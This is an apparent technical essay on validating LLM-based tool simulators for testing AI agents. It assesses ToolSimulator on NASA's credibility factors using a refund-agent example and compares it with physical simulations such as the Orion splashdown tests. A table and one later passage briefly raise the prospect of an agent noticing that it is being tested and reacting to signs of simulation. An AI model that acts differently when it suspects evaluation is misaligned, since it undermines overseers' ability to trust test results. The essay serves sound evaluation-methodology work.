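Use assessment also remains difficult, because the agent chooses the calls and the tester can't know beforehand whether it will stay within the domain of validation. A store of recordings can at least help the tester notice when it doesn't, since each call without a match is a sign that the agent has gone beyond the recorded evidence. The tester can count those calls and report them with the result, as NASA requires when a simulation runs outside its limits.

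## ToolSimulator: a worked credibility assessment

Research groups built the simulators described so far, but developers can also get one ready-made. AWS's *ToolSimulator* (2026), published on April 20 by Amazon's cloud-computing business, introduced a framework of the same name for testing agents with simulated tools. The framework is part of Strands Evals, the testing kit for Strands Agents, which is a toolkit for building agents. A shop could connect its refund agent to ToolSimulator with a few lines of code, so it is a realistic system to assess on all eleven of NASA's factors.

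### How ToolSimulator answers a call

Strands Agents asks the developer to write a Python function for each tool, with a name, a short description and the types of its arguments. The function can be empty. When the agent calls it, the following happens:

1. ToolSimulator intercepts the call, so any code inside the function never runs.
2. It checks the agent's arguments against the tool's schema.
3. It puts the schema, the arguments, the required reply format and the current state into a prompt, and a language model writes the reply.
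4. It checks the format of the reply.
5. It adds the call and the reply to a history, which later prompts include.

ToolSimulator's state is text made up of a starting description, such as "one charge of $100, nothing refunded", and the history of calls. Tools with the same state label share a history, so a lookup tool can take an earlier refund into account. But ToolSimulator doesn't store the amount left to refund as a number, so the language model has to work it out again at every call.

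Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* recommends inspecting the state before and after a run to confirm that the agent's calls had the right effects. After a refund test, the state contains the original description and a list of generated replies. If one of those replies wrongly reported success, the state will contain the same mistake.

By default, the history holds only the last 20 calls for each state label. If an agent refunds $25 and then makes 20 more calls, the refund drops out of the history. The starting description still lists the full $100, so the simulator may approve a $100 refund that Stripe would reject. Runs this long are not unusual, since runs in SIMSAT averaged about 27 calls. A developer who knows about the limit can easily raise it.

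The format checks use Pydantic, a Python library that compares data with a declared structure. They prevent malformed replies, but a badly chosen structure can lead to false successes. In the flight-search example, the status field defaults to "success", so a reply that left out the status would pass the check and could reach the agent as a success. The order-tracking example requires an order number, a status and a delivery date, and has no field for errors. If the order doesn't exist, the model still has to supply a delivery date. A shop that copied this design for refunds would require the model to produce a refund record even when the refund should fail.

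Developers can make the invented data more realistic by adding summary statistics from a real database to the starting description. For refunds, these statistics would produce plausible amounts, but an average charge of $60 doesn't help the model determine whether a particular charge has $75 left to refund.

Strands Agents describes the simulated replies as "authentic". The documentation gives no figures for how often they match a real tool's replies.

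### What wrong replies do to a release decision

The intended use is to decide whether the shop may release an agent that issues card refunds of up to $100 without a person's approval. The simulated tests are the shop's only evidence, so NASA's full standard applies, as in the earlier example.

Suppose the agent sends one refund request in each of 100 tasks. Stripe would accept 80 of the requests and reject the other 20, for example because they exceed the amount left to refund on the charge. If a task counts as a success when Stripe accepts the refund request, the correct success rate is 80%.

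If the simulator wrongly accepts 12 of the 20 invalid requests, the measured success rate is 92%. If it also wrongly rejects 8 valid requests, the rate falls to 84%.

| | Simulator accepts | Simulator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe would accept | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Stripe would reject | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The simulator got 20 tasks wrong, but most of the errors canceled out, leaving totals of 84% and 80%. A developer who compared only these totals might conclude that the simulator is accurate to within four percentage points.

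They would not cancel in the same way for another agent. Let *s* be the share of requests that Stripe would accept, *α* the share of invalid requests that the simulator accepts, and *β* the share of valid requests that it rejects. The measured success rate is

m = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α = α + (1 − α − β)s.

In the example, *α* is 12/20, or 0.6, and *β* is 8/80, or 0.1. If half of another agent's requests were invalid, the test would report 75% instead of 50%.

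By the same formula, when the shop compares two agents, the simulator multiplies the difference between them by 1 − α − β, which is 0.3 here. If 90% of one agent's requests are valid and 80% of the other's, the test reports 87% and 84%. With 100 tasks each, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the shop could miss a real difference of ten points.

A shop that has measured *α* and *β* can correct the total:

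s = (m − α) / (1 − α − β) = (0.84 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.8.

The correction is sensitive to the estimate of *α*. With an estimate of 0.5 the shop would calculate 85%, and with 0.7 it would calculate 70%. The correction also can't recover behavior that the test never produced. Some agents respond badly to a refusal, and this agent met one in only 8 of the 20 tasks where Stripe would have refused.

The kit's LLM judge is unlikely to detect the 12 false successes. According to Strands Agents, the judge reads the record of the conversation, including the tool replies, and answers yes or no to whether the user achieved every goal. A record with a refund marked "succeeded" and a satisfied customer would probably get a yes. The developer can instead give the judge explicit criteria, such as "the agent never requests more than $75 on this charge", so that it can fail the agent for the request itself, whatever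 the simulator replied. Adding such criteria takes little effort, but they only catch mistakes that somebody anticipated.

### A validation plan for the shop

To find out how often ToolSimulator gets refunds wrong, the shop needs real calls to compare it with. For each call, the shop should record the request, Stripe's reply and the relevant data before and after. Without the earlier data, a mismatch could mean either that the simulator has the wrong rule or that it started from a different balance. The later data reveals silent errors. The shop should set aside the test calls before it writes any descriptions or code, and sort them into four types.

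| Type of call | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up a charge after a partial refund | Every amount and status in the reply |
| Single write | Add a note to an order | The reply, and the note in a later lookup |
| Multiple writes | Refund $25, which changes the charge, the shop's balance and the list of refunds | The reply, and all three changes in later lookups |
| Error | Request more than remains of the charge | Whether both systems refuse, and for the same reason |

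Sorting calls by type matters because accuracy can differ greatly between types, as it did in EnvSimBench between calls that made no changes and calls that made several. An overall score would mostly reflect the most common type.

Suppose 300 independent test calls produce no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

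(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099.

The result therefore supports an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. A single error among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%. Even at a 1% error rate, about 10% of ten-call tasks would contain at least one wrong reply if errors were independent.

The bound applies only to calls like those in the sample. If 290 of the 300 calls were lookups and only 10 were requests that Stripe rejects, the bound for rejected requests would be about 26%. A shop that wants a 1% bound for each of the four types needs 300 calls of each, or 1,200 in total. The calls also have to be independent. One wrong balance can cause errors throughout a conversation, so ten calls from each of 30 conversations could provide as little evidence as 30 independent calls, which would raise the bound to almost 10%.

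Errors will be the hardest type to collect. If Stripe rejects one refund request in 20, the shop needs 6,000 recorded requests to find 300 rejections. It can create more rejections in Stripe's sandbox, but the referent for those would be the sandbox instead of the live service.

The recordings will also come mostly from employees, who may never try to split a refused refund into smaller ones. After a simulated test, the shop should therefore draw a random sample of the agent's own calls, recreate the starting data in the sandbox and send the same requests there. A new version of the agent may make different calls, so it needs a new sample.

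Simulating timeouts and lost connections doesn't require a language model. Strands Agents has a feature that makes a chosen tool fail in these ways, and it works with ToolSimulator. However, its simulated timeout cancels the call before the tool runs. With a real payment service, the connection can also fail after the refund has gone through, and an agent that tries again could pay twice. The shop would have to add that case itself.

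#### Keeping the state in code

The most important change to the simulator is to store charges, refunds and the shop's balance in an ordinary database and use code to determine whether each request succeeds. The language model then receives the outcome and writes the rest of the reply, and a final check compares the reply's amounts and status with the database. Developers can supply ToolSimulator with a state registry, which is a natural place to connect the database. The shop would still have to write the refund rules and the final check.

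This change would prevent most false successes, except those caused by a wrong rule in the code. It would also remove much of the reason for using ToolSimulator for refunds, because a program that already determines the outcome can easily write the refund record too. The language model is still useful for other tools, such as a search through customer emails, where coding every possible reply would take too long.

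#### Fixing the model and testing sensitivity

The shop also has to name the exact language model behind the simulator. Otherwise, the toolkit uses its default. Strands Agents lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the default for agents written in Python, but an earlier edition of the page listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An update to the toolkit could therefore replace the model after the shop has validated it. NASA advises retesting after changes to the compilers, libraries and hardware under a simulation, and a new language model is a much bigger change than most of those.

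The model writes a new reply at each call, so fixing the version doesn't guarantee identical replies, although the documentation for the failure feature describes them as "reproducible". The shop should send every test request several times and count how often the outcome changes.

Sensitivity tests measure which changes affect the outcome. NASA expects a simulation to be sensitive to the same things as the real system. A simulated tool's reply to a $25 refund request should change when the remaining refundable amount drops from $25.00 to $24.99, but not when somebody rewords the tool's description.

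*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue et al., 2026) reviews several methods for such tests. In the Morris method, the tester starts from a random combination of settings, changes one setting at a time and records how much the result moves, then repeats this from other starting points. A large average movement means the setting is influential. If the movement varies a lot between starting points, the setting probably interacts with others or has an uneven effect. With *p* settings and *r* starting points, the method takes r(p + 1) evaluations. The shop might vary eight settings, including the model version, the length of the history and the wording of the descriptions. Ten starting points would then take 90 evaluations, or 9,000 simulated calls if each evaluation uses 100 calls. The shop could afford that many calls to a language model, but it could not run the same test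 with live refunds.

The plan ends with a review by people who work on neither the agent nor the simulator. Barbedienne and colleagues criticize credibility frameworks, including NASA's, for relying largely on what developers report about their own models, especially when outside suppliers provide the models. The shop depends on one supplier for ToolSimulator and possibly another for the language model.

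### Grades before and after the plan

The grades below are unofficial, and another assessor could reasonably differ by a level on some factors. "As supplied" means the shop connects its refund tool with the default settings and does no validation. The second grade assumes that the shop carries out the whole plan, that the simulator's errors stay within the limits the shop has set, and that the reviewers are satisfied.

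| Factor | As supplied | Reason | After the plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 0 | The model's knowledge of refunds comes from undisclosed training data | 1 | Documented rules and records determine every outcome, but nobody can estimate the uncertainty in the training data |
| Verification | 1 | Documented format checks, but no evidence that replies follow the tool's rules | 2 | Documented tests of the database, the rules and the final check; only samples of the model's wording |
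| Validation | 0 | No refund-specific design and no comparison with Stripe | 2 | Good match with live and sandbox replies, but limited coverage of rare errors and long sequences |
| Technical review of development | 0 | No published review | 3 | Independent review of the other capability factors |
| Management of development | 0 | No documented roles or accuracy requirements | 2 | Approved requirements and formal version control for code, prompts, recordings and model |
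| Use assessment | 0 | Text-only state is unsuitable for approving refunds | 1 | Suitable design, but this is its first use |
| Input pedigree | 0 | The model may invent the starting data | 2 | Starting data from the shop's records, with an estimated mix of customer requests |
| Uncertainty | 0 | No list of sources | 2 | Measured error rates and variation between runs, with a simple calculation of their effect |
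| Robustness | 0 | No sensitivity results | 2 | Measured effects of some settings, but not of combinations |
| Technical review of use | 0 | No review of this test | 3 | Independent review of the other results factors |
| Management of use | 0 | No record of how the shop runs the test, and no fixed model | 2 | Approved procedure and a full record of versions and settings |

The zeros mean that evidence is missing, not that ToolSimulator is inaccurate. Most general-purpose software would get similar grades before anyone tested it for a particular use. ToolSimulator's developers couldn't supply much of the missing evidence because they don't know which tools a customer will simulate or what decision depends on the result.

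The verification score of 1 for ToolSimulator as supplied is generous. The format checks arguably meet the conditions for level 1, but an assessor who wanted evidence about refund rules would give a 0.

Data pedigree is the most debatable grade after the plan, because undisclosed training data would normally keep it at 0. A 1 is arguable because code sets the status and amounts and a final check rejects any reply that doesn't match them, so the training data is no longer significant. If the shop let the model decide whether a refund succeeds, the grade would have to stay at 0, no matter how many test calls matched.

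Validation stays at level 2 partly because the test would probably have to rely on the sandbox for some errors. A refund that fails weeks later or becomes pending for lack of funds is hard to produce on demand in a live account. The shop might reach level 3 after recording live refunds for a year, if enough of these rare cases occurred.

Use assessment is low because there are no earlier uses to compare this one with, and more testing can't change that. NASA treats past success with similar decisions as evidence in its own right. The grade could rise after the shop has approved several versions of the agent and compared their refunds with the predictions.

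If a simulator provides the only evidence for a release, a shop could sensibly require a 3 for validation and a 2 for use assessment. ToolSimulator would miss both thresholds even after the plan was carried out, so the shop would still need the trial with real refunds and an employee's approval. Strands Agents' best practices for ToolSimulator similarly recommend live tests in addition to simulation for "critical production paths".

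### Combining simulated users, tools and judges

The grades cover only the simulated tools. In a full test with the kit, a language model can also play the customer, and another can judge the result. Strands Agents gives the simulated customer a generated profile and a goal, and the conversation ends when the customer decides the goal has been achieved or after a set number of turns.

Validating the three parts separately may not show how accurate they are when they work together. If each part is still right in 95% of tasks when combined with the others, and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 86% of tasks (0.95³). Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Neither calculation applies if the parts' individual accuracy changes when they are combined.

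Barbedienne and colleagues, who include engineers from Renault and Stellantis, studied this problem for simulations that join models from several teams or suppliers. Acceptable errors in each model can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole, and a model may receive inputs from other models that fall outside the conditions it was validated for. The researchers compared five frameworks and regulations, including NASA-STD-7009B, and found that none provides a systematic method for judging a combined simulation from its component models.

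The judge is the clearest example for the refund agent. Suppose people agreed with 95% of its verdicts on records of real refunds. In those records, "succeeded" meant that Stripe had accepted the refund. In a simulated test, "succeeded" may be a false success, so the judge could read every record correctly and still approve all 12 false successes in the earlier example.

The simulated parts can also work from inconsistent facts. In one of the kit's sample test cases, a customer writes, "I was charged twice for my last order", and success is defined as an identified billing issue, a processed refund and a satisfied customer. The simulated customer gets a profile based on this outcome, but the tool simulator has no record of the two charges unless the developer adds them to its starting description. If it generates an order with a single charge, a good agent will decline the refund, the customer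 will keep complaining, and the judge will probably fail the agent wrongly, even though each simulated part behaved plausibly. A developer can prevent this by generating the customer's story and the tools' starting data from the same record.

An early mistake can also hide how the agent would have behaved later. After a false success, the simulated customer may treat its goal as complete and end the conversation, so the shop never learns how the agent would have handled a refusal and an angry reply.

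The simulator and the judge may also make the same errors. The kit's example code names no model for the agent, the tools or the judge, so all of them presumably run on the toolkit's default. If that model wrongly predicts that a card refund fails when the shop's balance is too low, the simulator will return a false error and the judge will accept it. Using different models should help somewhat, but models from different companies can make the same mistake, as four of them did with the equipment-return tool in EnvSimBench.

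The shop therefore has to test the combination directly. It can run the same 100 tasks with Stripe's sandbox in place of the simulated tool, an employee in place of the simulated customer, or a person in place of the judge, and count how many verdicts change. Replacing one part at a time takes four sets of runs, including the fully simulated one. This could miss problems that appear only when two particular parts are used together, such as a judge that is reliable with real replies but not with simulated ones. Testing every combination takes eight sets, or 800 runs.

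Barbedienne and colleagues suggest an experiment that takes less work to find out which part matters most. Engineers replace one model in a combined simulation with a deliberately worse version and see how much the final result changes. They can't remove the model altogether, because the next one would lose its inputs. The kit can corrupt a chosen share of the values in tool replies, but for refunds it would be more informative to turn 5%, 10% and then 20% of correct refusals into successes. If the judge's verdicts barely change, the test is not measuring how the agent handles refusals, and the shop needs different tasks or a different judge before it can use the result to approve a release.

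## How the errors differ from those of physical models

Engineers developed many of their methods for checking simulators by modeling physical systems, where equations predict quantities such as loads, temperatures and electric currents. NASA's model of a space capsule landing in the sea shows what these methods can establish and what stays uncertain after years of testing. Some of these methods have no counterpart for an LLM tool simulator.

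### NASA's splashdown model

The Orion capsule returns astronauts to Earth by parachuting into the ocean. For much of its structure, splashdown produces the largest loads of the mission. Engineers predict these loads with LS-DYNA, a commercial program for simulating impacts. *Trajectory Reconstruction of Orion Ground Test Article Water Impact Tests*, by Lugo, Karlgaard and colleagues, describes three parts of the model: the capsule's structure, the water and the air above it, and the parameters that govern how the water and the structure interact.

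Ansys' *AWG ERIF Test Case 8* gives two reasons for checking the model with drop tests: nobody had verified the analysis, and its results were very sensitive to the inputs. Vassilakos and Mark (2018), in *Orion Ground Test Article Water Impact Tests*, describe four test campaigns, which became steadily more realistic:

- In 2009, engineers dropped simple metal and composite shapes into an indoor pool.
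- In 2011, they dropped a mock-up capsule 59 times and used the data to adjust the interaction parameters.
- From 2011 to 2013, they made 20 drops of a full-size mock-up with Orion's shape and mass. Adding horizontal speed showed that the parameters needed further changes.
- In 2016, they made ten drops of an early prototype fitted with a heat shield that had already flown in space. Each drop produced about 530 channels of data.

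The published comparisons from the earlier campaigns are mixed. *Elemental Water Impact Test* describes dropping an aluminum tank head into water from heights of 2 to 12 feet. LS-DYNA predicted the peak accelerations accurately but consistently underestimated how deep the tank head would plunge, and the report recommends adding at least 20% to the predicted depth. Changing the stiffness of the coupling between water and structure barely affected the prediction, so tuning it couldn't have fixed the error.

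Horta and Reaves, in *Evaluation of Two Crew Module Boilerplate Tests Using Newly Developed Calibration Metrics*, found a larger problem with the pressures on the mock-up. They used seven nearly identical drops at one angle and eight at another. At each moment they combined the readings of 33 sensors into one number,

Q = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₃₃²),

and recorded its highest and lowest values across the drops. They then ran the model 28 times for one angle and 35 times for the other, varying the speed and angles of impact more widely than the test team's own estimates of uncertainty. Some measured values still fell outside the simulated range. Horta and Reaves concluded that they could not reconcile the tests with the model as it stood.

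Neither Vassilakos and Mark nor Lugo and colleagues give a figure for how closely the final model matched the loads measured in 2016. The 2016 tests also helped to set a "Model Uncertainty Factor", which engineers apply to the simulated loads when they design the capsule. An engineer can design for a load 20% above the prediction, for example, but a shop testing a refund agent can't add a margin to a result like "succeeded", because it isn't a number.

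### Power predictions for the space station

Better numbers are available for a model that predicts the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays. *Comparison of ISS Power System Telemetry With Analytically Derived Data* (Fincannon, 2002) compares the model's predictions with measurements from five periods when the station or a space shuttle shaded the arrays. The predictions depend partly on albedo, the share of sunlight that Earth reflects. Nobody had measured albedo for those periods, but its historical average is 27%.

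| Period | Error with average albedo | Error with another albedo |
|---|---|---|
| Free drift, December 2000 | 20% too low | 2% too low (albedo 40%) |
| Shuttle fly-around, February 2001 | 8% too high | 4% too high (albedo 15%) |
| Assembly work | 4% too high | Not given |
| Change of attitude, August 14, 2001 | 6% too high | Not given |
| Shuttle fly-around, August 20, 2001 | 1% too high | 2% too low (albedo 15%) |

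Fincannon concludes that the predictions were within 6% of the measurements, but with average albedo, only three of the five cases were that close. Satellite images from December 2000 showed heavy cloud, which is a good reason to use a higher albedo. Fincannon gives no similar reason for the lower value in February.

NASA uses this comparison as an example of level 4 for validation, which requires test points that completely span the operating domain. That grade seems generous, because Fincannon examined five of the more than 5,500 orbits the station made in the first year after the arrays were installed, all in the same flight mode. Level 3 would be easier to defend. Experts can evidently be lenient about physical models too, although here anyone can check the grade against the measurements.

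### Numerical, parameter and model-form error

Numerical error occurs because a computer solves the equations only approximately. Parameter error comes from wrong values for inputs such as the albedo. Model-form error comes from equations that leave something out or describe it wrongly, so it remains even when the solution is exact and the inputs are right.

Let y(h, θ) be the result with grid spacing *h* and input values *θ*, let y(0, θ) be the exact solution for those inputs, and let *θ\** be the correct inputs. The total error is then

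y(h, θ) − y_real = numerical error + parameter error + model-form error,

where

- numerical error = y(h, θ) − y(0, θ)
- parameter error = y(0, θ) − y(0, θ\*)
- model-form error = y(0, θ\*) − y_real.

Engineers can estimate the numerical part without any real-world data. A splashdown program divides the water and the capsule into small cells, and smaller cells usually give a more accurate solution. Suppose three runs, each with half the spacing of the one before, predict peak loads of 1.100, 1.025 and 1.00625 times some reference load. Once the cells are small enough, the error should shrink in proportion to a power of the spacing:

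y(h) = y(0) + Chᵖ.

Halving *h* then divides the error by 2ᵖ, and the gaps between successive results shrink by the same factor:

2ᵖ = (1.100 − 1.025) / (1.025 − 1.00625) = 0.075 / 0.01875 = 4, so p = 2.

This is second-order convergence. If the error shrinks fourfold each time, the remaining error is one-third of the last gap, and the limit is

y(0) = 1.00625 − 0.01875/3 = 1.000.

The finest run is therefore about 0.6% too high. Engineers often widen such an estimate by a safety factor. Patrick Roache's grid convergence index commonly uses a factor of 1.25 for three grids, which gives a margin of about 0.8% here. Engineers can also test the convergence assumption with a fourth run at half the finest spacing, which should give about 1.0016 if the assumption holds.

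The limit of 1.000 is the exact solution of the model's equations, which may still describe the sea inaccurately. Suppose a drop test measures 1.080, and the correct inputs would have given an exact solution of 1.030. The errors of the coarsest run are then +0.100 (numerical), −0.030 (parameter) and −0.050 (model form). They add up to +0.020, so the coarsest run is within 2% of the measurement, while the exact solution of 1.000 is 7% too low. This is why NASA wants verification to come before validation. A team that skips verification may accept a model whose errors happened to cancel in the tested case.

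To estimate the parameter error, engineers vary the inputs within their uncertainty, as Horta and Reaves did. If neither this nor tuning can produce a match, NASA suspects the form of the model. The process can be slow, as each of Horta and Reaves's runs took more than 28 hours on a desktop computer. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells and roughly twice as many time steps, so one finer run would take about 19 days.

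### What replaces the grid?

An LLM tool simulator has no grid to refine and no equations with an exact solution. A developer can use a larger model or let it reason for longer, but neither has a known rate of convergence. In EnvSimBench, extended reasoning made little difference to most models' accuracy.

The closest equivalent is to generate a reply to the same request many times and take the most common answer. This removes random variation, but the result converges on the model's usual answer even when that answer is wrong. If the simulator reports success 70% of the time for a refund that Stripe would reject, a majority vote among three replies is wrong 78% of the time, and a vote among 101 is almost always wrong.

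Developers can still tell two causes of error apart by supplying the correct data first, as MCP-Persona did. One cause is wrong or missing data, such as an unknown charge balance, which is closest to parameter error. The other is a wrong rule, which is closest to model-form error. The separation is less clean with a language model because extra data in the prompt can also change which rule the model applies.

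Physical simulations have another internal check, conservation of energy. If the total energy in a simulated splashdown grows without a cause, engineers know that something is wrong before they run a drop test. Similarly, ordinary code can check that the amount a payment tool has already refunded plus the amount still refundable equals the original charge. But a refund on a charge that never existed can pass this check, and no such rule exists for the replies of many other tools, such as a search through customer emails.

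### Errors that look normal

Language models learn which text usually follows other text, so when they lack a fact, they tend to supply a typical one. Suppose Stripe accepts 950 of 1,000 refund requests, and the simulator has no data on the balances. If it always gives the most likely reply, it will be right 95% of the time but wrong about all 50 rejections, and accuracy on rare replies matters most in a release test. If the simulator instead reports success at random in 95% of cases, its overall success rate will match Stripe's, but it will still return about 47 false successes and about as many false errors.

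The typical response depends on the prompt, so the errors aren't always biased towards success. Most of the mistakes that Castellani and colleagues found in SynthTools were false errors. False successes and false errors are both hard to notice because they have the right format and reasonable values.

Errors in physical models can look normal too, such as a plunge depth that is 20% too small on a graph. But that error was consistently in one direction, so engineers could correct for it with an allowance. An LLM simulator that fills gaps with typical values may be right for long stretches and then wrong about the one unusual account in the test.

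### One cent or one character

Engineers can't drop a capsule at every possible angle, so they rely on the loads changing gradually between tested angles. Suppose the simulated and real loads differ by at most *ε* at a tested angle, and each changes by at most *L* per degree. At an angle *d* degrees away, the difference is at most

ε + 2Ld.

If *ε* is 5% of the design load and *L* is 1% per degree, the loads at an untested angle three degrees away differ by at most 11%.

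Software has no useful value of *L*. If $75.00 of a charge is still refundable, Stripe accepts a refund request for 7,500 cents and rejects one for 7,501. An agent that types "ch_418" instead of "ch_481" may get an error or refund another customer. A simulator can answer a request wrongly even when it answers both neighboring requests correctly, so interpolating between validated points fails for any simulator of such a tool, including one written entirely in code.

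Interpolation can also go badly wrong in physical tests. Horta and Reaves used simulated pressures at the 33 sensor positions to estimate the pressures at 2,148 points on the heat shield, and in some areas the error was far larger than the pressure itself. When an algorithm chose 33 better positions, the error fell about a thousandfold, because pressure spreads across the shield in wave-like patterns and can be estimated between well-placed sensors. By contrast, the status of one customer's charge usually provides no information about another's.

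Physical systems have thresholds as well. NASA's *Langley Research Center* lists a pitch of 50.2 degrees for one of the 2016 tests, but Vassilakos and Mark measured 43.8 degrees at impact. According to Lugo and colleagues, the capsule plunged deeper than planned, left the water and struck it again, which put significant loads on the structure. The difference of a few degrees helped cause the second impact. Still, such thresholds usually separate broad regions in which interpolation works, whereas a refund tool has a threshold at every customer's balance.

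For software, testers should look for the rules and test each one on both sides of its limit. NASA also specifically advises checking simulation code for mistakes at the boundaries of conditions. With ten independent yes-or-no conditions, testing both sides of each one separately takes 20 calls, while testing every combination takes 1,024. That is feasible if the tester knows the conditions, but Stripe doesn't publish its code.

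A language model may also treat two identifiers alike because their text is nearly identical, even when the real tool would treat them differently. A coded simulator with the correct data would avoid this mistake.

### Updates and shared mistakes

Physical simulations also change when engineers update their software or computers, but engineers can control when this happens and test the effect. LSTC's *Orion Water Landing Model* documents an LS-DYNA test that runs the Orion splashdown on different types of processor and compares the results, with set pass/fail criteria. The document also gives the software version.

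A company that hosts a language model may change it without notice, leaving the shop to detect the change from the replies. If an update alters 1% of replies at random, a fixed set of 300 test calls has a 95% chance of producing at least one altered reply. If it alters 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. Even these figures assume that an unchanged model gives the same reply each time. The problem comes from the hosting, since a shop that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can avoid unannounced updates.

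A more serious problem arises when the agent and the simulator make the same mistake. For example, an agent might treat Stripe's refund amounts as dollars and send 25 for a $25 refund. Stripe would refund 25 cents, but a simulator that made the same mistake would report a $25 refund, and the agent would pass the test.

Let *a* be the share of tasks in which the agent has some misconception about the tool, *b* the share in which the simulator has the same one, and *ρ* the correlation between them. The share of tasks in which the simulator hides the agent's mistake is

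ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If *a* and *b* are both 5%, the share is 0.25% when the mistakes are independent, about 3.1% when the correlation is 0.6, and 5% when they always coincide. In the last case, the test would never expose this kind of mistake, even though the simulator is right in 95% of tasks.

No published test of a tool simulator seems to measure this correlation between the agent's errors and the simulator's. It is probably highest when both run on the same model, as in SIMSAT, though different models can also share mistakes, as they did in EnvSimBench. A developer could measure it by also sending the agent's calls to the real tool and checking whether the simulator accepts mistaken calls more often when it runs on the same model as the agent.

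Physical engineering has a version of this problem. Vassilakos and Mark explain that engineers are designing Orion's structure with LS-DYNA simulations. If the model underestimates a load, the engineers may build a part too weak, and the part will still appear strong enough in the same model. Water drop tests can reveal the mistake because the loads in them don't depend on LS-DYNA. In the refund example, Stripe's replies have to provide that independent check.

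### Which problems come from the language model?

A developer can check whether a problem comes from using an LLM by imagining the same tool simulated with ordinary code. Any problem that would remain comes from the tool or the test setup.

| Problem | With a coded simulator | With a physical model |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny change in the input reverses the outcome | Remains | Occurs at some thresholds |
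| Important data is missing | Remains unless the developer copies the data | Common, as with albedo |
| The real system changes after validation | Remains | Occurs when engineers modify the hardware |
| Missing facts get typical values | Mostly disappears; the code can report missing data | Possible in models that learn from data |
| Identical calls get different replies | Disappears unless the code uses random values | Usually small |
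| A supplier changes the simulator without notice | Disappears if the developer keeps the code | Avoidable with a fixed software version |
| The simulator shares the agent's misconceptions | Can remain if a language model wrote the code | Similar when one model serves for both design and checking |
| The tested system reacts to signs of simulation | Can remain if the data looks artificial | Absent for a capsule |

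Replacing the language model with code therefore solves only part of the problem. Code with the right rules would mostly eliminate cases where the reply is correct but the data behind it is wrong, which were common in EnvSimBench. But a coded copy of Stripe with invented customers could still make an agent suspect that it is being tested, and the copy would still need checking at every limit.

### Are physical models any better?

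A defender of LLM tool simulators could reply that engineers also rely on models with unknown errors and adjust those models until they fit. Orion's engineers changed the interaction parameters after two of their campaigns, and Fincannon's best results depended on the choice of albedo. NASA acknowledges that a complex simulation may need hundreds of adjustments, and that a change that improves one scenario can worsen others. A developer does something similar when rewriting a simulator's prompt after every mismatch.

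Physical models also involve guesswork, but physical laws give engineers a reason to expect results from one test to apply to another. The same laws of motion govern an aluminum tank head in a pool and a capsule in the Pacific, so it made sense to begin with the tank head. Even then, the corrections from vertical drops were not enough for landings with horizontal speed. A prompt change that fixes a simulated refund tool gives much less reason to expect better replies from a simulated booking tool.

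Machine-learned surrogates, which engineers already use in place of slower simulations, are more like LLM tool simulators than physical models are. NASA warns that developers can bias a surrogate by tuning it to unrepresentative data, or fit it so closely to the validation data that it performs badly on other cases. Both can happen when a developer tunes an LLM tool simulator.

A surrogate model usually has a short list of numerical inputs. If engineers trained one on impact angles from 15 to 45 degrees, a line of code can flag a request for 50 degrees. But a tool call can contain any text, and the right reply can depend on all the calls before it, so it is much harder to recognize when a language model has left its tested range.

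The best argument for the simulators is that developers can often compare them with real tools cheaply. Orion's engineers made 89 capsule drops in three campaigns from 2011 to 2016, and NASA lists four more in 2021. Guo and colleagues sent 200 requests to each of thousands of real APIs when they built MirrorAPI. Developers with this much access can check the calls the agent actually made, so they don't need to interpolate.

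This argument works well for weather forecasts and other lookups, and fairly well for payments if the supplier offers a good sandbox. It fails for tools that don't exist yet and for actions that nobody can safely repeat, which are two of the main reasons to use a simulator. If the real tool is cheap and safe to call, a developer should consider having the agent use it in the test.

### Can a model of an open system be validated?

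Some critics doubt that even physical models can pass what engineers call validation. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that numerical models of natural systems cannot be verified or validated. They used "verification" to mean proof that a model is true, which is a much stronger standard than the engineers' check that a simulator follows its specification.

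They argue from the fact that natural systems are open, meaning that scientists never know all the inputs and outside influences can change the outcome. When a prediction fails, it is hard to tell whether the theory or one of the many supporting assumptions was wrong. When it succeeds, a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors might have canceled, as in the coarse-grid example. A model that matched the past can also fail when conditions change. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can only partially confirm a model, and that models are most useful for guiding further study and challenging existing ideas.

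Rykiel (1996) replied in *Testing Ecological Models* that validation shows that a model meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, not that the model is true. The modeler therefore has to specify the purpose, criteria and context beforehand. Roache (1997) objected more sharply in *Quantification of Uncertainty in Computational Fluid Dynamics* that Oreskes and colleagues relied on the everyday meanings of technical terms and ignored error tolerances and ranges of applicability, but he agreed that validation is very difficult in geophysics.

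The replies are right that engineers can validate a model as accurate enough for one decision without showing that it is true in general. But even under that definition, several models can fit the same evidence. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues found programs that reproduced past records perfectly but gave wrong answers about changed conditions.

Whether a software tool is an open system depends on who is testing it. The small Python environments in EnvSimBench are closed because their code and data, along with the computer's clock, determine each reply. With the same access to its own systems, Stripe could test its refund tool as a nearly closed system. For the shop, the tool is open because banks, employees and other programs can change the result of a refund, and Stripe can change its rules after the test. The shop can still report that its simulator agreed with Stripe on, say, 297 of 300 partial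 card refunds in November. This is more informative than calling the simulator "validated", and the next tester can try to repeat the result.
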